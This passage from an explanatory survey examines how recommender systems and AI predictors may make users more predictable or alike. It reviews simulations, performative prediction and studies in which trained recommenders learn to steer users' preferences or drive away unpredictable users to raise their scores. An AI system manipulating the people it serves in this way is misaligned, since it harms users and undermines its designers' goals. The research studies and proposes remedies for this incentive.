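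For averaging, the contrast is partly between how opinions move and where they end up. Someone at +1 with two contacts in the same camp and one at −1 moves to 0.50 after one round of averaging. With 19 contacts in the same camp and one at −1, they move only to 0.90. Denser camps therefore slow the averaging but don't change where people end up. The comparison also includes no human groups, so it shows that the two kinds of model give different results but not which is right.

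### Believable agents and accurate ones

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies, including RecAgent, that simulated social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as posts by real users or the results of earlier experiments. But 22 relied mainly on subjective judgements, including 15 that used nothing else. Typically, researchers or paid raters judged whether the behaviour looked plausible. Some studies used another language model for this, even though such models tend to favour their own output.

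Plausibility is a weak test because language models are good at producing plausible text, and untrained raters struggle to tell it from human writing. One test of RecAgent was more objective. Agents had to pick out the films that real MovieLens users had gone on to watch, and they did about 68% better than the best older simulator and only 8% worse than human volunteers. This supports using RecAgent to simulate film choices, but it doesn't show that agents respond to their friends' opinions as people do, which the conformity test depends on.

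For simulations of how algorithms affect social media, Larooij and Törnberg recommend checking the behaviour that drives the result, such as what users share, how they respond to what they see and whom they connect with. They also warn that a language model may reproduce a well-known social pattern because its training data describes it. That data probably includes many descriptions of echo chambers, so an echo chamber among simulated users may come partly from the research that the simulation is supposed to test.

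Although the same prompt can produce different replies, most of the reviewed studies drew their conclusions from a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in mid-2025. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, ten times each, would take 1,000 runs and cost about $5,000. Some studies are also very small. *Towards Recommender Systems LLMs Playground (RecSysLLMsP)* (Bojić, Dodevska and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of feed using only three invented users, and says that future work should check whether such agents behave like people.

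The October study does better on repetition, with ten runs per condition and tests of several models and topics. But its results depend on how a post changes a reader's opinion, and it has no human data on that.

### Conformity that comes from the model

Language models may be more inclined to go along with others than people are. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) examined this using pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but comply because each believes the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a neighbourhood rule to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it.

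Between 64% and 94% of the opponents conformed in public, depending on which of eight language models played the agents. The prompt had encouraged this, since it included a statement that others seemed to support the policy and an instruction to try to fit in. With both removed, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, and it rose for one model. More capable models did not consistently conform less, so switching to a stronger model may not solve the problem.

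Next, a message appeared in the discussion expressing serious concerns and asking whether anyone shared them. This set off a surge of open opposition in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, and in none with one of those seven. In human societies, such a false consensus can collapse quickly once people discover that others share their doubts. Simulated societies may therefore make norms look more stable than they are.

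The percentages are somewhat uncertain because YS counted neutral statements as conformity and classified statements by keywords, a method that agreed with human judgement 82% of the time in a check on one model. Removing the two instructions also left another source of pressure in place, a separate description of who backed the policy. In the leaf-blower scenario, this description included a warning that opponents could look anti-environment. Above all, the study did not test people in the same scenarios, so it can't show that the agents conformed more than people would.

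Two other studies do suggest an excess. In *OASIS*, a simulator for up to a million agents, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that agents on a simulated Reddit were more susceptible than people to the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes influence later ones. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *DEBATE*. They had 2,788 people in the United States discuss controversial topics in groups of four and report their private opinions before and after on a six-point scale. They then simulated the discussions with language models that were given the participants' backgrounds and initial opinions.

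In the human groups used for testing, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 on average. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B played the members of the same groups, it fell by 0.34. People and agents both moved towards the views of those they talked to, but the agents moved further. After the model was trained further on conversations from other human groups, the fall was 0.06, slightly less than among people. Researchers can therefore correct the bias at least partly if they have human data to train on.

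An excess of this kind could explain much of the convergence in RecAgent's film ratings. Chuang and colleagues' comparison is more relevant there than YS's, because RecAgent asked agents for their own scores instead of observing what they said in front of a group. Conformity is less likely to explain the October study's main result, since a stronger pull towards other people's opinions would usually reduce polarisation across a population.

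Comparing simulations with and without a recommender does not remove such biases. In the October study, recommendations nearly doubled the number of agents who read each post. If agents react too strongly to posts, whether by agreeing or pushing back, the simulation will also exaggerate the effect of showing them more posts.

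## When a predictor gains by changing its users

The recommenders in the simulations so far rank items by popularity, similarity or expected appeal. They change people only as a side effect, and are not rewarded for making users easier to predict. A self-interested predictor is one whose reward, or whose owner's profit, rises when its predictions about users come true. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that such a system has an incentive to change its users.

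Russell's example is an algorithm that fills a social media feed to get as many clicks as possible. It can show people what they like, but Russell wrote that it does better if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then reliably supply things they will click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably. An algorithm that learns only from results could therefore push people towards extremes without anyone intending it.

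*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage. Its author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that existing ones do. The author argues that changing people is hard, so any gain in accuracy would be lost in noise and small compared with the gain from better matching content to existing tastes. The author also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them something new. For example, someone who discovers a YouTube channel may predictably watch its next videos without any change in preferences.

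Russell's argument combines the goals of predicting users accurately and maximising clicks, which can conflict. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but useless for maximising clicks. Accuracy is the simpler goal to analyse. Long-term planning and the pursuit of profit create further incentives, which the next section covers.

### Learning and steering

Economists worried about predictions that change their own targets long before machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose a poll forecasts a vote share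 of $\hat{y}$ for a candidate, and voters who like to back a winner make the result $0.4 + 0.3\hat{y}$. A forecast of 50% then produces 55%, but a forecast of 57% produces 57%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They write $\theta$ for a predictor's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once that predictor is in use, and $\ell$ for the error on one data point. The performative risk is the average error on data that the predictor has itself influenced:

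$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The settings appear twice in this formula, so there are two ways to reduce the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them. If a platform replaces a predictor with settings $\phi$ by one with settings $\theta$, the new risk is

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

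The first term measures how well the new predictor fits people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracket measures how much the error changes because people respond to the new predictor. Reducing the bracket is steering, which Russell warned about.

Plain retraining accounts for only the first term, because it fits each new predictor to the latest data. If the process settles, it reaches a stable point, where the predictor is the best one for the data it produces. This predictor can differ from the optimum, which is the predictor with the lowest performative risk.

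Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins, but the formulas also fit two equally large groups of users who choose between A and B. Without any influence, the first group picks A with probability $0.5 + \mu$ and the second with probability $0.5 - \mu$. The predictor forecasts $0.5 + \theta$ and $0.5 - \theta$. People respond by moving towards the forecast, so the probabilities become $0.5 \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$. If the error is the squared difference between forecast and choice, retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.2, the results are:

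| Predictor | Forecast of A for first group | First group picks A | Second group picks A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.250 |
| After one retraining | 70% | 74% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimum | 83% | 77% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal predictor forecasts that 83% will pick A, although only 77% will, because the higher forecast makes people's choices more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining would undo the exaggeration. The next version would forecast the 77% in the data, and later ones would return to 75%.

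In this example, steering makes people more predictable and less alike. The chance that two people, one from each group, make the same choice is 42% without influence, 37.5% at the stable point and 36% at the optimum. If people tend to do the opposite of the forecast, $\varepsilon$ is negative and the best predictor understates the difference between the groups.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if people's responses are weak enough, and that under further conditions the stable point is close to the optimum. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable point can also be the worst possible one. In a version of their counterexample, the predictor chooses a number $\theta$, people respond with $z = 0.75\theta$, and the error is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. For any given $z$, the best choice is $\theta = z$, so retraining moves $\theta$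 from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56 and on towards 0. But once people have responded to the new $\theta$, the error is $-0.25\theta^2$, which rises with each retraining, from −0.25 to −0.14 and on towards 0, its highest possible value.

Miller and colleagues find the optimum by estimating how people respond to different predictors and then choosing the predictor with the best expected result. A platform that only retrains on its logs may change people in ways that happen to benefit it, but it doesn't search for such changes. Russell's argument therefore applies to systems that involve something more, such as planning, experiments on users, or a process that selects predictors by their results.

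How much people respond also limits what a predictor can gain by steering them. *Performative Power* (2022), by Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and Meena Jagadeesan, defines a firm's power over a population as the largest average change in people's data that any of its actions could cause. A firm with little of this power can't do better than it would with ordinary learning. A monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power. This makes the forum author's doubt precise, since the gain from steering must be small wherever recommendations hardly move people.

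Rising accuracy alone doesn't show whether a platform is learning to predict its users or changing them. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI's apparent accuracy rose over repeated rounds because people changed their choices, although the prediction policy stayed fixed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the same problem with recommenders that keep learning. The system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

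### When accuracy favours conformity

Whether predictable users also become alike depends on what the predictor knows about them. In a made-up example, one user picks A 90% of the time and another picks B 90% of the time. Only one of two predictors can tell them apart.

| Users' behaviour | Accuracy if it can tell them apart | Accuracy if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| One picks A 90% of the time, the other B | 90% | 50% |
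| Both pick A 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| One always picks A, the other always B | 100% | 50% |
| Both always pick A | 100% | 100% |

Making both users favour A helps only the predictor that can't tell them apart. Making each user fully consistent helps only the one that can. Entropy, the measure of how hard a choice is to guess, shows why:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;U) + H(Y|U)$$

Here $Y$ is the choice and $U$ is the identity of the user. As with the Bach and metal listeners in the first section, the pooled entropy $H(Y)$ exceeds the average entropy of individual users, $H(Y|U)$, by $I(Y;U)$, which measures the differences between users. In the example, $H(Y)$ starts at 1 bit, with 0.53 bits from the difference between the users and 0.47 bits from inconsistency within each. Making both users favour A removes the 0.53 bits, while making each user consistent removes the 0.47 bits but increases the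 difference between them to 1 bit.

When a predictor has every user's identity, its remaining uncertainty is only $H(Y|U)$, so it gains when individuals become more consistent, whether or not they become alike. Without any identities, its uncertainty is all of $H(Y)$, and it can also gain from conformity. Personalisation therefore removes the direct reward for making users alike but keeps the reward for making each of them more predictable.

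Real recommenders are somewhere in between. Suppose the predictor identifies the user correctly with probability $q$, which is at least one half, and each user picks their favourite with probability $p$. At first, the predictor is right with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

If both users come to favour A, the predictor is right with probability $p$. If each becomes fully consistent, it is right with probability $q$. Conformity therefore raises accuracy more when $q$ is smaller than $p$, which means the predictor identifies a user's favourite less reliably than the user chooses it. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, accuracy starts at 74% and rises to 90% through conformity, but only to 80% through consistency. Conformity should help the predictor most with new users, shared accounts and people whose tastes the recommender describes badly.

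If the B-lover moves gradually towards A, that user first becomes harder to predict, and at the halfway point each choice is a coin toss. A predictor that can tell the users apart, and keeps only changes that raise its accuracy, would therefore reject the first step. If the predictor can't tell them apart, its accuracy rises at every step, from 50% to 90%. Small improvements therefore lead the first predictor to make each user more consistent, while the second makes users more alike.

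A predictor that recognises everyone may still gain by making people alike if one option is easier to turn into a habit than another. If people can learn to pick A 99% of the time but B at most 90%, the predictor is right 94.5% of the time when it strengthens one user's habit of picking A and another's of picking B, and 99% of the time when it moves both to A. It may also gain by making people alike if the platform can influence them only through a message that everyone sees, because it then can't strengthen separate habits. The same may be true if people's choices depend on what they expect others to do, because changing one person's choices then changes other people's too.

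A more accurate recommender can make people more alike even when it has no incentive to change them. In their simulations of confirmation bias, Tang and colleagues found that higher recommendation accuracy worsened homogenisation. They set the accuracy themselves, and the recommender gained nothing from the change in its users.

### How training can bring out the incentive

A platform can also make its users more predictable on average by losing the unpredictable ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this possibility along with changes in individual users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system's own outputs cause in the data it receives. Designers sometimes want this, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender that gets better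 results by driving away the readers it can't predict has changed the task it was meant to solve.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and learning to act on it. If some users are easier to predict, any recommender scored on accuracy could do better by driving away the others. But an algorithm that improves each prediction separately doesn't account for how its recommendations affect which users come back. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in that case, and they asked whether a different training method could reveal it without changing how success is measured.

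Krueger and colleagues mainly tested population-based training, in which several copies of a system, called learners, train in parallel. At set intervals, the method replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. They treat it as a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process improves an inner learning process.

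They built two very simple tests, which they call unit tests. In the first, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If each number otherwise has a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an expected total squared error of 2. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the learner does better overall by making a worse guess for the second number.

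Ordinary training passed the test because its guesses stayed near zero. They stayed there because each training step reduces the current error, which the bad guess increases. With population-based training, learners often failed. If a learner's second guess happens to be above 0.5, its total error soon becomes low, and the selection step copies it.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

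| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set their agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Agents without meta-learning almost always defected. Agents trained with population-based training, a form of meta-learning, often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations and with short intervals between selections.

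Krueger and colleagues identified two likely causes. One is that selection depends on results over a longer period than learning does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer process that added up rewards over several steps, agents again learned to cooperate, but not when the process used the reward from only one step.

The other is a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that usually repeats itself mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −0.5, so cooperation can look better even at a single step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed for this reason in 10 of 30 runs without meta-learning. It failed only when the researchers started the agent with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting; otherwise, the agent always learned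 to defect.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice now will have moved to another copy by the time the benefit arrives, so the next learner collects it. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

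### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and more loyal types are more likely to appear. A small neural network chooses the article type for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their type's interests. The measure of success is how accurately the network predicts the clicks.

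Two rules let the recommender change its audience. The loyalty of the user's type, $g_x$, changes in proportion to that type's interest in the top article:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat{y}}$$

where $W_{x,\hat{y}}$ is the interest of user type $x$ in the recommended article type $\hat{y}$. A negative interest makes the type less likely to return. The second rule adds 0.003 to $W_{x,\hat{y}}$ and then rescales that type's interests to a fixed total length. Seeing a topic at the top always increases interest in it, and the other interests shrink in comparison. The first rule represents people leaving a site that doesn't suit them, and the second represents the tendency to believe a claim more after repeated exposure.

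Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial had 20 learners, which started with the same user population and then developed separately. Population-based training selected for the most accurate learners every ten steps, and accuracy rose faster and higher than without it. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type.

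Prediction can lead to uniformity this way without anyone conforming, because the users who remain are alike and the others have left. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) develops a similar idea mathematically. It treats the predictor's accuracy for each group of users as that group's evolutionary fitness, so repeated retraining helps to determine which groups remain.

However, the collapse to one type is not evidence that the recommender exploited its incentive. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the environment. A type that gains loyalty appears more often, which gives it more chances to gain loyalty, whichever algorithm chooses the articles. The relevant result is that meta-learning increased the shift.

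Faster learning alone might have caused this increase, since better recommendations also build loyalty sooner. To test this, Krueger and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in both users and interests than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller changes when it was below. They conclude that only relatively strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The comparison makes faster learning a less likely explanation, but simulations at the same accuracy can still differ in other ways, such as how long they have been running.

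The results also depended on the rates of change. They held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. The published formulas are incomplete. They rescale each user type's interests so strongly that no article type could attract more than about 24% of that user type's clicks, so a recommender could never predict clicks with 60% accuracy. The experiments must have used either a sharper rule for clicks or a different measure of accuracy, and anyone repeating them would need to know which.

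On the news site, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and it mainly made ordinary training less effective. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site drift apart, so a learner that moves between them meets audiences that need different recommendations. A platform's regional audiences would differ in the same way, so the unit tests are a poor guide to how well context swapping would work in practice.

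### A predictor whose goal is accuracy

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) simulates people who, unlike the users of the toy news site, know about the predictions and respond to each other. The predictor publishes a forecast of what each person will do, and its objective is accuracy. In many settings, everyone ends up doing the same thing, which leaves them all worse off.

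Each agent's group consists of itself and its neighbours in a network. An agent can cooperate, which costs a share $c$ of its money, or defect, which is free. If the proportion of cooperators in the group reaches a threshold $T$, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, each agent faces a probability $r$ of losing its original endowment. When $c$ is smaller than $r$, an agent gains by cooperating only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short of the threshold. The game could represent the protection of a shared natural resource.

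Suppose that ten agents form one group, that five cooperators are enough, and that everyone trusts the forecast. If the predictor forecasts that five particular agents will cooperate, each of them expects four others to do so and sees that a fifth is needed. The remaining agents expect five cooperators and leave the work to them, so the forecast comes true. If the predictor forecasts seven cooperators, everyone expects at least six others to cooperate, so everyone defects. If it forecasts three, everyone considers the effort hopeless and also defects. The retrained predictor then forecasts no cooperators, and everyone defects again.

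If the forecast is that four agents will cooperate, those four each expect only three others to cooperate, so they defect. The other six each expect four, so they cooperate. The retrained predictor forecasts that these six will cooperate again. Each agent now thinks its own help is unnecessary, and cooperation ends. The first forecast can have anywhere from zero to ten cooperators, and cooperation continues only if it has exactly five. If all eleven numbers are equally likely, the group ends in universal defection 91% of the time. With 100 agents and a threshold of 50, the figure is 99%. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that, for a single group in which success needs more than one cooperator, the probability of universal defection approaches 1 as the group grows.

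When all ten agents defect, they behave alike and forecasts are perfect. Forecasts are also perfect when five agents cooperate and five defect, but retraining reaches universal defection more often because far more starting points lead there. With an endowment of 1, a cost of 0.2 and a risk of 0.4, agents average 0.9 in the mixed outcome and 0.6 when everyone defects, but judging a predictor only by its accuracy does not favour the better outcome.

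The agents behave alike because they share a forecast and face the same calculation. Each makes the best choice given what it expects the others to do. None of them copies others or wants to fit in, so they don't conform in the psychological sense.

In a fuller version, trust depends on past accuracy. An agent compares how likely its neighbours' actions were under the forecast with how likely they were under its own expectations. For example, say an agent with one neighbour starts with 50% trust in the forecast. The forecast gave the neighbour a 10% chance of cooperating, while the agent expected 80%. If the neighbour defects, the agent's trust in the forecast rises to 82%. Accurate predictions thus increase the predictor's influence, which can help later predictions come true.

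Góis and colleagues tested this version on a network of 20 agents, a few of whom had many neighbours. A neural network made the forecasts over games of 20 rounds. When they trained it for accuracy, cooperation was very low unless the threshold was only 0.2 or 0.3. Training it to maximise the number of successful groups instead raised cooperation but made the forecasts less accurate. Some networks of agents make this trade-off unavoidable. In a chain of three agents with a threshold of two thirds, each end agent needs the middle one to cooperate. But if both ends cooperate, the middle agent's own group succeeds without its help, so it defects, and no accurate forecast can lead to success for everyone.

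These results show that a predictor optimised only for accuracy can make a population uniform, even when a varied population would be just as predictable. But they come from a game in which universal defection is usually self-fulfilling and agents calculate their best responses without error. They don't show how often people face such a game or whether people would respond to forecasts in this way.

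### Taking away the reward for steering

If a predictor scores better when the world becomes more predictable, one remedy is to change how it is scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies a decision-maker who asks an AI what would happen under each of several actions and then chooses one. Suppose the first action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second a 25% chance. A common scoring rule gives the predictor the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it understates the first action's chance as 20%, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because the worse action has the more predictable result.

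Hudson proposes asking two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus its rival's. Making the world more predictable then raises both scores, so the gain cancels out. Suppose one predictor gives the first action a 20% chance of a good outcome and the other honestly gives it 50%. The decision-maker can act on the more favourable forecast and take the first action, and the honest predictor then expects to score 0.22 more than its rival. Hudson proves that with suitable decision rules, the decision-maker always takes the best action in equilibrium. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

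The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. The method also separates the AI that predicts from the person who decides, whereas a feed recommender both predicts what someone will click and chooses what to show them, which influences whether they click. A platform would have to separate these roles to use the method, or find another way to score predictions without rewarding their influence.

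Hudson lists several ways a predictor could steer outcomes even if its designers never train it to. It may search for the prediction with the best expected score. A selection process, such as population-based training or competition between companies, may favour it for its results. Or it may learn from historical data, which it could not influence, and then behave the same way in a setting where it can influence outcomes. Checking only whether a system trains on past data would therefore miss some of the risk.

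Another approach is to penalise a recommender for changing people. Ashton and Franklin object that some changes are welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helping. They propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, meaning what people want their own preferences to be, and ask for consent before trying to change their preferences. They concede that a system could then try to change the meta-preferences instead. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people rather than reward a system for keeping them the same, because a system rewarded for fixed preferences would have an incentive to shield its users from good arguments.

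## Steering users for profit

A predictor that is scored on accuracy does better when its users become more predictable. Companies, however, earn money from clicks, sales and viewing time, and can earn more by making users less predictable. Suppose an advertiser pays a platform a dollar per click, and a user clicks on 2% of the ads. If the platform raised the click rate to 10%, revenue would be five times as high, but a forecast of "no click" would be right only 90% of the time instead of 98%.

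Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that the pursuit of profit leads firms from predicting people's behaviour to controlling it. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she traces this shift to Google, which after the dot-com crash of 2001 began using records of people's searches to match ads to them. Its revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004. She says firms that sell forecasts of behaviour competed first for more data, then for more intimate data, and eventually found that the surest way to predict behaviour is "to intervene at its source and shape it". One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which led players to shops and restaurants that had paid to take part.

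Zuboff adds that firms want whatever behaviour their business customers have paid for, not conformity to social norms. That behaviour may be a visit to a pizzeria for one player and to a pharmacy for another. Her thesis therefore implies that people become more predictable, but not that they become alike.

Some of her evidence fits the simpler motive of selling more. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that changing the behaviour of just 5% of people still means that 5% do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. If no customer would have bought the product before, the chain could have predicted every customer's choice. After it gets 5% of them to buy, it can't tell in advance which ones will.

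A firm that profits from engagement may gain from variety. Suppose a listener plays 60% of suggested jazz songs after a folk song but only 30% after another jazz song, and plays 50% of suggested folk songs after jazz. If the feed alternates the two, the listener plays 55% of suggestions, compared with 30% if it suggests only jazz. The mixed feed earns more, even though the all-jazz feed is easier to predict because a forecast of "won't play" is right 70% of the time.

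The writer Cory Doctorow doubts that firms have the power Zuboff describes. In a summary of his reply to her, published by Boing Boing (2020), he blames monopoly rather than an AI-enhanced ability to brainwash people. According to a review in boundary 2, he thinks that firms mostly persuade by dividing up the market, trying to deceive it and exploiting their dominance, and that finely targeted ads don't always work.

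A profit-seeking system will therefore end up steering people only if changing them is more profitable than serving them as they are, and if it can change them at a low enough cost. It must also act on the incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with too little data or training may never do so. They add that planning further ahead creates more opportunities to steer people, since no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step.

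Even then, steering may help the user if the system is rewarded for outcomes that also benefit the user. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) observe that technical papers often equate a recommendation's relevance with its click rate, although clickbait raises clicks without benefiting the user.

### A recommender that plans ahead

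Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a case in which all these conditions held. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The probability that a user picks item $x$ is proportional to

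$$s(x)\,e^{\beta\,x\cdot u}$$

where $s(x)$ is the item's share of the recommended list, $x \cdot u$ is its match with the user's preference $u$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks good matches.

This consistency depends on what the user likes. At 80° on the circle, $\beta$ is 1, and at 270° it is 4. If half the items in a list match a user's preference perfectly and the other half are at right angles to it, a user at 80° picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user at 270° 98%. Users at 270° are both more predictable and more engaged, so the two goals coincide here.

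All users start with preferences near 130°. They tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one. A recommender can therefore change what they like by changing what it shows. With random recommendations, preferences drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole sequence moved them the other way, to 270°. A myopic recommender, trained only on engagement from its next list, moved them in the same direction as the long-term recommender, but less strongly.

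Users ended up alike as well as predictable, but their similarity follows from the design, in which one position gives the recommender the highest reward. If two opposite positions gave equal rewards, the recommender could do as well by moving each user to the nearer one. Carroll and colleagues mention that one position might also be the most rewarding in practice, because a platform may have more content for some preferences than for others. The platform would then have a reason to move everyone the same way.

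Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that the recommender would act on its incentive. Their simulation shows that long-term training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real platforms meet those conditions.

### Estimating and penalising the change

They propose that platforms estimate such changes before deploying a recommender. First, the platform trains a neural network on past records of the lists users saw and the choices they made. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed choice rule turns that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the records. The platform then simulates the new recommender by drawing a list from it, using the network to predict the user's choice, adding both to the user's history and repeating.

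To judge the results, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change, and the other is the change that would occur with random recommendations, their stand-in for having no recommender. They then value each chosen item by the user's current preferences, the initial ones and those the user would have developed with random recommendations.

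For example, suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, while random recommendations would have moved them to 80°. If the user picks an item at 270°, it scores 1 by their current preferences, −0.77 by their initial ones and −0.98 by those that random recommendations would have produced, for a total of −0.75. If the user had instead ended up at 105° and picked an item there, the total would be 2.81. Training a recommender to maximise this total, instead of current engagement alone, penalises it for moving people far from both their initial preferences and where random recommendations would have led them.

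The table shows the value of the chosen items over a whole sequence when the researchers used the simulated users' true rules to train and judge the recommenders.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
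| Long-term with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, long-term training produced the most engagement, but users judging by their initial preferences would have found the recommended items worthless on average. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduces engagement only slightly, but in their table it reduces the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, a loss few firms would accept voluntarily.

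The estimates were also less reliable for the more manipulative recommender, where accuracy mattered most. When the network had to infer the users' rules from past records, it estimated the total for the unpenalised long-term recommender at 8.9 instead of 6.3, and the total for the penalised one at 14.9 instead of 16.1. It still ranked the two correctly, but it overrated the unpenalised one. Past records may contain too few people whose preferences had moved as far as that recommender moved them.

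### Which changes people want

The penalty depends on how far preferences move, not on whether the user welcomes the change. Suppose two people who never exercised come to love running videos. One had hoped for years to become more active, while the other now neglects their family. If their preferences have moved equally far, the penalty is the same. Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that no such method can work without knowledge of meta-preferences.

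Clicks don't reliably show whether people want the preferences they have. Someone who enjoys a programme and someone who watches it but wishes they didn't like it can leave identical records. Returning both to their initial preferences could keep the second person in a habit they want to break. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it. They also compare asking for consent with film classification, which warns viewers about content before they watch.

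People may also care how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste by learning about a subject but object to acquiring it through manipulation. Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline for "natural" change either, because they depend on what is in the catalogue. If 90% of a catalogue is celebrity gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip, and the "natural" change in Carroll and colleagues' model would be towards liking it.

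### Products that look better than they are

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) reply to Zuboff that changing users' behaviour can be good for them, for example by directing them to better products. They use an economic model to study when it harms users. In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The user learns about a product by using it, because bad products eventually produce bad news and good ones never do.

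Some bad products are "glossy" at first, meaning they hide their faults. One of the paper's examples is the mobile game *Candy Crush*, which attracts players with sophisticated graphics and early success, then earns money from in-game purchases. While a product is glossy, the user gets no bad news about it, so the user's confidence grows and the platform can charge more. The gloss wears off at a rate $\rho$.

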